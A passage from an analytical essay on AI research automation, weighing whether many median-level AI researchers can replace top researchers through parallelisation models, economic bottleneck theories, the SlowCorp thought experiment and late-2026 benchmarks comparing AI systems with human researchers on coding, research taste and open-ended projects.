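Lifland and Kokotajlo agree on the gap between median and top researchers but differ on how fast AI climbs the scale. That difference is enough to make the doublings lengthen slightly under one's estimate and shorten under the other's. With Lifland's new slope, the ratio at which the doublings switch between lengthening and shortening falls from 5.3 to about 4.6, not far above his estimate of 4.

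The revised settings do not translate directly into a faster takeoff, because the August model also allows for the time needed to train new models. Halstead allowed for further delay in his overall forecast, because real AI research has more steps that depend on one another than the model does. He gave a 25 per cent chance that these bottlenecks would make the takeoff last at least six months.

Halstead also took the evaluation as evidence about coding, reasoning that if AI is closer to human-level taste than he had thought, it is probably closer to human-level coding too. In his comments on the December model, Kwa had similarly wondered whether coding and taste were two ends of one spectrum, running from small tasks to large ones. If they are, a separate taste score is partly redundant, and progress on long coding projects would also be evidence about taste.

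In December 2025, Kokotajlo did not expect much evidence about takeoff to arrive within a year, and he thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values. The P-Zero evaluation changed some of those values within eight months. The disputes over averaging, and over what an SD is worth beyond the best human, are unresolved.

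## Can many median researchers replace one top researcher?

An AI company may be able to run AI systems as good as its median researcher well before it can run ones as good as its best. It could then try to make up for the lower quality by running many copies, since each extra copy needs only more compute. This works if extra copies keep adding enough, unless the research includes a step that none of them can do.

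### Trading headcount for quality

Extra researchers add less and less, because they duplicate one another's work and spend more time coordinating. Economists often represent this by raising headcount to a power below 1, the *parallelisation exponent*. At an exponent of 0.5, four times the staff produces twice the output. If a staff of top researchers produces *r* times as much as an equally large staff of median ones, the median staff catches up once it is *N* times as large, where *λ* is the exponent and *N*^*λ* = *r*. Solving for *N* gives:

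*N* = *r*^(1/*λ*)

The table shows how many median researchers it takes to match each top researcher. The ratio of 3.7 is the AI Futures Model's figure for taste, and 6.25 is the *AI 2027* survey's figure for research as a whole.

| Median-to-top ratio | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 14 | 78 |
| 6.25 | 14 | 39 | 450 |
| 10 | 27 | 100 | 2,150 |

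Two forecasters could agree that top researchers are 6.25 times as productive as median researchers and still disagree about whether it would take 14 or 450 median researchers to match one top researcher.

The formula, like the survey, compares whole staffs. It is less useful for estimating how many median researchers could replace one top researcher on a mixed team, because colleagues can already do the top researcher's routine work, and the replacements would have to provide whatever direction that person gave everyone else.

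The numbers in the table are also too low if quality and headcount affect different things. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies all of a company's research effort, while extra staff add only to experiment throughput. With Redwood Research's weight of 0.55 on labour, the exponent on headcount falls from *λ* to 0.55*λ*. Matching a taste ratio of 3.7 then takes about 30 median researchers at a parallelisation exponent of 0.7, 116 at 0.5 and 2,800 at 0.3. Speed is a much better substitute for taste than headcount is. On the same assumptions, a staff of median researchers working 11 times as fast would match a staff of top researchers.

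### Where no number is enough

A power law has no upper limit, so the formula always gives some number of workers, even when no number would be enough.

Fixed experiment compute can limit how much extra coding labour can speed up research. If even unlimited coding labour could speed it up by less than 3.7 times, which is within the AI Futures Project's range, no number of median coders could match what the best researcher's taste would add.

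In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones worked out how low such ceilings could be. In his model, progress depends on many research tasks, and a parameter sets how much a slow task holds back the rest. His main examples use the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to its smallest values. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, their harmonic mean never rises above 2.

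Jones supposes that machines already do tasks that account for a third of research spending. Making the machines infinitely good at those tasks would multiply the rate of progress by only 2.25. An unlimited supply of free workers confined to the same tasks would have the same effect. To match a 3.7-fold gain from quality, the tasks that extra workers can do would have to account for at least 48 per cent of spending.

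In this model, the range of tasks an AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If AI took over half of the tasks that people now do and did them infinitely well, progress would be at most nine times as fast. An AI that took over 80 per cent of those tasks would speed up progress by about as much if machines were only ten times as productive as they are now. AI with ordinary ability across the whole job could therefore be worth more than AI with exceptional ability at half of it. Many median copies would still fail if they couldn't choose research directions.

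The evidence for the harmonic mean comes mostly from research teams. Jones cites work he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found bottlenecks in all of them, typically about as strong as the harmonic mean implies. That work looked at differences in the people on a team, not in their machines. He adds that in economics, his own field, a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but the field has not sped up to match. He also expects the answer to differ between fields. Pure mathematics and software design are nearly all cognition, but much of particle physics is experiment. AI research combines both, since its product is software and its experiments need scarce chips.

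Adding median researchers can also fail to help because none of them would have the necessary idea. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models this by placing questions along a line, with a single known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, and their guesses become less reliable with distance. Beyond a certain distance, they give no answer because a guess would do more harm than good on average. Geniuses can answer any question exactly, but at a cost that grows with the square of the distance.

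As an illustration, let the line be one unit long and let routine workers be useful up to 0.25 from the middle. With a moderate cost for geniuses, the values per question are:

| Distance from the known answer | Value of a routine worker's answer | Value of a genius's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 |

Half of all questions lie more than 0.25 from the middle, and a million routine workers would answer none of them. The workers all reason from the same known answer to the same guess, so a second worker adds nothing.

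In this example, a manager with only a few geniuses should assign them to questions just past the point where routine workers give up, rather than to the remotest ones. Geniuses add most there because their own costs are still low. Agrawal and colleagues expect human geniuses to move to the remotest questions once AI geniuses become available. In the long run, they expect AI to replace routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses. Commenting on the model in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) describes the evidence on displacement so far as mixed.

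Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2019), in *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. If digital technology makes capital and ordinary labour abundant, but both depend heavily on genius in fixed supply, growth comes to depend on genius.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the top. If 60 per cent of the apples are within the robot's reach, any number of robots will leave the other 40 per cent on the tree. A person who works long enough to pick 60 per cent has picked as many as all the robots together. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human, "but two agents are not as good as two humans."

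Cunningham and Shetty's example of a tree with high branches is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon, a new training method that people devised during the contest, cut the training time by 21 per cent. Two of the improvements credited to AI systems replaced slow operations with faster equivalents and saved about 1 per cent each. The comparison dates from April 2026, and Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to reach higher branches. They are comparing people with AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to top and median researchers if some ideas are beyond the median ones.

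A sharp limit of this kind exaggerates the problem for human researchers, because ordinary scientists occasionally have extraordinary ideas. If each median researcher independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the idea a project needs, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 researchers would find it, and a 95 per cent chance with 3,000. Copies of one AI share blind spots, so their chances are not independent. Someone also has to recognise the good idea. If 3,000 researchers each make a proposal and the company has enough compute to test only ten, it still needs a top researcher's judgement to choose which ten.

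In both the question line and the apple tree, one worker's discovery doesn't help the next worker. In practice, everyone else can build on a top researcher's result. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that each human discovery opens up room for discoveries by agents, and that their model leaves this effect out. Median copies should therefore be worth more at a company that keeps its best scientists than at one that replaces them.

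### Three imaginary companies

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approached the same trade through a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). They describe three companies that have the same total amount of compute but very different staff:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
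| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI takes over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers working 50 times as fast as people. It fits fifty years of research into one calendar year, so the table gives it few chips over a long period. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp by roughly the same amount in the other direction.

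The argument starts with a guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If reducing researchers' speed, number and quality slows progress tenfold, increasing them should speed it up about tenfold. AutomatedCorp's increase in staff is also larger than SlowCorp's reduction, and Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that AutomatedCorp would be about 20 times faster than NormalCorp. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be far slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster has to explain why returns to labour drop off just at the level of today's human researchers.

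The guess of 20 is close to what Redwood Research's formula gives. Speed contributes a factor of 50. A 50-fold increase in staff contributes about 3.2 at an exponent of 0.3, and raising everyone to the level of the best contributes 2.5 if the halfway assumption from *AI 2027* is right. Multiplying these factors and raising the product to the power of 0.55, labour's weight, gives a research speedup of about 27, or 16 without the gain in quality. The formula doesn't independently support the guess, because the 0.55 is Greenblatt's own estimate.

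At an exponent of 0.3 and a ratio of 3.7, AutomatedCorp would need 78 median researchers to replace each elite one, or almost 16 million in total. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the 200,000 elite researchers use about a fifth of the company's chips. If each median copy used as many chips as an elite one, the replacements would need about 16 times as many chips as the company has, so the replacement is feasible only if each median copy uses far fewer.

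Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why the steps down and up might not be the same size. A person does less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week, because starting a project takes time. Parallel work also gets less efficient as staff grows, so they divide the staff by 5 on the way down but multiply it by 50 on the way up. These two changes have about the same effect if the exponent is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000.

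Quality is harder to balance. SlowCorp loses its best people but its median stays the same, while AutomatedCorp's median rises a lot and its best people are no better than before. Greenblatt and Lifland concede that losing a few excellent researchers could hurt more than having many copies of them would help. They could have avoided the problem by making everyone at SlowCorp worse, and everyone at AutomatedCorp better, by the gap between the median and the best researcher. But AutomatedCorp's best researchers would then have been far beyond any human, and Greenblatt and Lifland thought the first fully automated company would be more likely to have many researchers at the level of the best humans.

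How individual taste combines into a company's taste determines whether losing everyone above the median has a larger effect than copying the best researcher. Under the AI Futures Model's simple average, the loss is only about 8 per cent, far smaller than the gain from copying. If the best researcher directs half of the experiments, the loss is larger, at a factor of about 2.4 against 1.5 for the gain. The two are equal under the halfway assumption. So the symmetry argument holds for quality only if the best researchers have a good deal of influence over a company, but not too much.

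SlowCorp has another handicap that is missing from the argument. It would have 625,000 H100s per employee but only one week to use them, which is less time than a large training run now takes. Companies have adapted their research methods to the chips and people they have, so a company suddenly put in such different conditions would struggle for a while. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have better methods for them and might not be ten times slower.

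Some critics expect compute to limit AutomatedCorp's speedup more than staff ever limited SlowCorp, just as a farmer with a hundredth of the water would grow much less wheat but one with a hundred times the water would grow little more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition system of 2012, and researchers have kept finding uses for both chips and people. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that what matters is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, which has not grown in the same way. The reply was that AI researchers could aim for a smaller training run and do many experiments close to that size, though this would set them back roughly four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter found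 this strategy plausible but still doubted that very small experiments would be informative, since researchers could hardly have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2.

Greenblatt and Lifland also assume away the lack of diversity among AI copies, for which the *AI 2027* calculation included a penalty of about one half. Applying that penalty would reduce their figure from 20 to about 10.

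### Counting in workers or in taste

Forecasters disagree about which unit to use to measure improvements in AI ability. The AI Futures Project uses taste, while Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's forecast, use extra parallel workers. Cunningham and Shetty group that forecast with models in which AI already matches human researchers and further progress reduces the compute needed to run it, so the same chips can run more AI workers.

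As long as the parallelisation exponent stays constant, the headcount formula can convert a researcher's taste into an equivalent number of median researchers. An SIAR, with about 51 times the median researcher's taste, is equivalent to 275 median researchers at an exponent of 0.7, about 2,600 at 0.5 and 490,000 at 0.3. In the AI Futures Model's median case, doubling effective compute makes an AI's taste 19 per cent better, which is equivalent to adding 41 per cent more workers at an exponent of 0.5 and 77 per cent more at 0.3.

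Converting top researchers into an equivalent number of median ones stops working when scarce chips cap what extra workers can add. Counting in workers then either understates what better judgement can do or requires meaninglessly large numbers of workers. This supports the AI Futures Project's choice in the case of a company with few chips and plenty of AI labour, the situation it expects after full automation.

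The case for counting in workers is that data exist. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year in recent years, and economists can compare that growth with the pace of progress. Nobody has a comparable record of a company whose average research taste rose while its headcount and compute stayed the same, so taste estimates rely on surveys of about a dozen people. But an exponent fitted to companies with a few thousand employees may be badly wrong for one with 200,000 AI researchers, let alone millions.

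The same data usually count all staff as interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, and separately for researchers and engineers, so that economists can treat them as distinct inputs. Economists could then test whether progress follows the number of senior researchers more closely than total headcount.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose a way to avoid converting AI into human units. They think the way human and AI researchers combine is poorly understood, because it depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI differs from people. They would instead measure how much research speeds up each time AI becomes more capable. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if three effects multiply to more than 1: the effect of research effort on algorithms, of better algorithms on AI's capabilities, and of more capable AI on research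 effort.

Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. If the figures for the other two effects are right, the feedback is about 60 per cent as strong as it would need to be to sustain the acceleration, though it seems to have been strengthening.

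The 9 per cent estimate measures AI's help to engineers, so human quality still matters. If the remaining bottleneck is what Cunningham and colleagues call a "lack of taste", engineers could become much more productive without research speeding up as much. If AI's taste improves quickly, the measure may miss part of the gain. In a July 2026 note (METR, 2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say the most uncertain link is the effect of AI capabilities on algorithmic progress.

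### Average scientists and the best ones

People were asking whether numbers can replace quality long before AI. In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to people of ordinary ability. He argued that specialisation let them do useful work in a small area, using methods they didn't need to understand deeply. Sociologists later used the term *Ortega hypothesis* for the idea that science rests on a mass of average contributions.

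Jonathan and Stephen Cole's *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) used citations in physics to test whether major discoveries depend on the work of average scientists. Even papers of minor importance drew disproportionately on the work of a small number of eminent physicists. The Coles concluded that most physicists contributed little to later discoveries, and suggested that science might advance as quickly with fewer scientists. If they were right, the exponent for adding average researchers is close to zero.

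Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff compared the references of a much larger set of papers, from 2003, in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010). In the life, health, physical and social sciences, highly cited papers referred to earlier highly cited papers more often than ordinary papers did. If the Ortega hypothesis were right, both groups would have drawn equally on moderately cited work.

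Citations are an imperfect test of the hypothesis, since eminent scientists get extra citations through the Matthew effect, and authors rarely cite the people who built the instruments, cleaned the data or found that a promising method didn't work. The finding also doesn't show that a science with fewer people would have had the same best papers, since nobody knows in advance who will write them. The studies of star scientists' deaths also have mixed results.

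Citations miss much of the work that AI companies would give to median copies, such as writing code, running experiments and checking results. Having many copies plausibly helps a good deal with that work. The citation evidence is more relevant to choosing problems, where it suggests that many ordinary choices add little to a few very good ones.

Weaker members of a research team can also hold back stronger ones. If a team's output follows the harmonic mean that Jones reports for the typical field, a researcher of ability 4 and one of ability 1 who share the work equally produce the same as two people of ability 1.6, and less than two people of ability 2. A company that split work equally between its best scientists and median AI copies could therefore waste much of the scientists' ability, though it would lose less if it gave the copies only the tasks they do well. The team estimates come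 from human scientists and inventors, who can't delegate tedious tasks to a thousand assistants and get the results within an hour.

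## How do present AI systems compare with median and top researchers?

By late 2026, AI systems far outperformed skilled researchers on some engineering tasks, but most ranked research proposals about as well as chance. Each of these measurements compares AI with a different kind of human, and few of those humans are clearly median or top researchers.

### Coding and running experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Many employees, though not all, think Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. This compares Claude with the company's ordinary engineers. The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how good Claude is relative to them, because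 people still direct the work and review the results.

Another test, run by Anthropic, gives a clearer comparison. Each new model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This human baseline is a skilled person with one working day, which is a lower bar than the best specialist with as much time as needed. The goal and the score are also fixed in advance, so an AI can try thousands of changes and keep whatever works.

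In Anthropic's description of seniority, new employees carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced ones design their own approach to a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. By the company's account, Claude can now find its own method for reaching a goal but remains far behind people at choosing goals. A separate copy of Claude rated it successful in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended engineering tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

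### The automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction and can complete tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

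Despite the job title, the definition measures tasks by how long they take a skilled researcher. A student intern might need weeks for the same task, so the system is well above a human intern at this kind of work, and the title describes its independence better than its skill. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, would already have chosen the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks in July 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*.

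OpenAI's own data show how limited that independence is. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and the analysis excluded those with uncertain outcomes. These interventions are consistent with the announcement, since the definition allows for human direction and human interns need help too. But the figure covers only tasks that would take a human at most a working day, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

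By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Agent hours can't be read as researcher-equivalents because they don't measure the quality of the work. An agent may write in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend hours on an approach that a person would have quickly dropped.

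Human attention also limits how useful the extra hours are. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study by Anthropic of its own workforce, which found that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for instructions, decisions or approvals. The share of interactive sessions that people used to set up and supervise AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. A company in this position gains little from adding agents, much as it would gain little from adding median researchers if nobody had time to direct them.

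OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. Word counts may understate planning, since a decision about what to try next takes only a sentence. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. According to Fortune (2026), the system planned for 2028 would set its own research questions, so OpenAI distinguishes an intern from a researcher largely by research taste.

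### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which research proposals are better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, using questions derived from real fellowship projects. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. A model gets a pair right when it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

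Scores from other researchers agreed with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. Of the 19 AI models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best with 60 per cent, and the others scored too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from guessing. Even 60 per cent is weak evidence of doing better than guessing. A model whose preferences were unrelated to the researchers' would do that well on 92 pairs about 3 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one of 19 such models would is roughly 40 per cent. Fable 5's score did rise from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer, and by as much in a harder version of the test, which counts in its favour.

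The ten researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and came from a fellowship programme and an independent research centre. They are probably closer to the median safety researcher than to the best one. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal (17 per cent) or not knowing earlier work (9 per cent). More came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave (23 per cent), or from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently (21 per cent).

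Agreement with these researchers is an imperfect measure of taste, because they can be wrong. Suppose every researcher is equally accurate and their mistakes are independent. If they agree 77 per cent of the time, each picks the better proposal about 87 per cent of the time. An AI that was always right would then score only 87 per cent, and Fable 5's score would mean it was right about 64 per cent of the time. If the researchers share a bias, an AI with better taste could even score lower than they do. The benchmark can show that a model is worse than these researchers, but it is much less able to show whether a model matches the median researcher or the best.

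The models' scores may also understate their ability to judge proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, but with only 18 such pairs, that is about three more correct answers.

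Training can make a large difference to results like these. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced published articles to short pitches that contained the research question and the theory but no methods or results. Evaluators had to say which of four tiers of journal had published each article. In management research, the comparison included 48 journal editors and editorial board members:

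| Evaluator | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading AI models | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of the editors | 41.6% |
| Best small model with extra training on journal records | 59.2% |

The best model was a small one trained on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their journal tiers, so its advantage did not come from general ability.

Correctness here means matching a journal's past decisions, not an expert's opinion. Gong and colleagues call journal tier a proxy for quality. The model may have learned which questions good journals like to publish, which would depend as much on fashion as on merit. The editors were also at a disadvantage, because they normally judge whole papers and a journal's decision depends partly on methods and data that the pitches left out. Agreement among the editors was only 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

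Gong and colleagues also reject citation counts as a yardstick, partly because citations build up only after a researcher has chosen a project.

Still, the journal study suggests that near-chance scores on proposals needn't reflect a lasting limit. An AI company has a more relevant record than any journal because it knows how its own past experiments turned out. A model trained on that record would be learning taste as forecasters use the term.

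Anthropic has tried to measure judgement by outcomes. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

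This comes closer to measuring taste than agreement with experts does, but it compares the model with researchers only at moments when they made a mistake. The model might have done worse than them at the moments when they chose well. Anthropic warns that the comparison isn't like-for-like and uses it to track progress between models. Even that progress is uncertain, since the 13-point rise is only about twice the standard error for samples of this size.

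### Whole research projects

AI systems' results on complete projects depend heavily on whether the task has a score. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open alignment problem of how far a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. On its scale, 0 per cent is the performance of the weak supervisor and 100 per cent is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents designed all their experiments themselves and reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

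If the two people each worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as many hours in total. With a parallelisation exponent of about 0.62, ten times as many workers of the same quality would produce 4.2 times the output, which matches the ratio of 97% to 23%. These percentages aren't an exact measure of output, because the last few points are probably harder to gain than the first. But the result doesn't show that the agents were better researchers than the two people rather than just more numerous. Two people are also too few to represent either the median or the top. Anthropic notes that humans chose the problem and the scoring method, and that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

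In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested projects with no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra chips to produce a publishable paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

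The authors gave the papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections, but the agents had done all the engineering. They debugged the chips they rented, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete manuscripts. Humans helped only with logistics, such as credentials and one software bug, and made a final request for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand. Nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and the group's median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent.

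The agents' initial ideas were close to those the human authors started with, but the agents' judgement failed afterwards. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents tried their most ambitious idea first, tested it on a small dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. AI reviewers never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of the agents' own checks, and they raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

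The comparison is demanding, since the human authors had spent months on their questions. A rejection doesn't show that the agents are worse than the median researcher, because conferences also reject many human papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the study. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly the same ways. Two questions are still a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models.

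Conferences had already accepted AI-written papers. In 2025, the main ACL conference accepted one by a system called Zochi, with human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence. A developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

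How much this failure matters depends on how much of AI progress needs open-ended research. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development is open-ended research. But incremental work also requires judgement whenever a company has more plausible fixes than it has the chips to test, so a lack of judgement would still slow it down.

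### The effect on the pace of research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, measured on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale of automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading is level 4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at or above level 3, where the AI does large portions of a task under close direction, and none is fully autonomous. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records.

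The index measures who does the work, not how well they do it, and it has no human benchmark. A task may move from level 3 to level 4 with only slightly better AI. The index also doesn't give a speedup. If the shares refer to working time, and AI saves people 80 per cent of their time on work it leads and 25 per cent on work where it collaborates, staff get through work about 1.6 times as fast. If the savings are 90 and 50 per cent, they get through it 2.2 times as fast.

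In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR estimated the speed-up in November, after a study in which Anthropic gave it internal data and access to staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and found that growth in computing power does not explain it.

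These findings are compatible. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the gain, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research's formula gives the same figure if everyone at the company works nearly four times as fast. The true effect could be somewhat larger, since AI was already helping a little in METR's earlier period.

In informal Slack polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast in October. Even if everyone worked 12 times as fast, progress would be only about three times as fast under Redwood Research's formula, a speedup at the top of METR's range. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already cited METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

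METR's estimate has weaknesses. It relies on benchmarks of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and noted its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

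### Why one position on the human scale is not enough

The results place AI at very different points depending on the skill and the human:

| Skill | Human yardstick | AI compared with that human |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Skilled researcher, one working day | Far better |
| Everyday coding | Anthropic's engineers | About equal |
| Well-defined tasks of a few days | Skilled researcher | Able to do them, with human direction |
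| Choosing the next step | Researcher who has just gone wrong | Somewhat better |
| Ranking safety proposals | Researcher with up to four years' experience | Worse |
| Open-ended project | Authors of a NeurIPS submission | Much worse |

Placing researchers on a single scale works fairly well for people because their skills tend to go together. Someone who can run hundreds of experiments without help has usually also learned when a result is too weak to publish. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could run the experiments but could not tell when a result was too weak to publish, so no human researcher is a good match for them. The AI Futures Model improves on a single scale by scoring coding and taste separately. But taste also involves more than one skill, since the agents proposed sensible hypotheses and then gave them up too easily.

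Averaging the skills doesn't settle the comparison, because the result depends on the kind of average. Suppose an AI has four times the median researcher's engineering ability and a quarter of the median researcher's judgement. With equal weights, an ordinary average puts it at 2.1 times the median researcher. If the two abilities multiply, as Shockley supposed, it equals the median researcher. The harmonic mean, which Jones uses for research tasks that limit one another, puts it at 0.47 times the median researcher.

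The same AI is much more useful as an assistant. If a median researcher supplies the judgement and the AI does the engineering, the harmonic mean rises to 1.6. This fits METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers use their models mainly as assistants, not replacements.

Such an AI also widens the gap between human researchers. Without AI, a top researcher with 3.7 times the median judgement but only median engineering ability has 1.6 times the median researcher's output, using the harmonic mean. If both have the AI do their engineering, the top researcher's output rises to 3.8 times what the median researcher produces without AI, and the median researcher's rises to 1.6 times, so the gap grows to 2.4 times. It would shrink again only once the AI's judgement had passed the median researcher's and begun to replace it.

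## Does alignment research depend more on top researchers than other AI research does?

The gaps that forecasters assume between median and top researchers come from work on making AI more capable. The survey behind *AI 2027* did not cover alignment research separately, and the gap there could be larger or smaller.

### A steep exchange rate or a threshold

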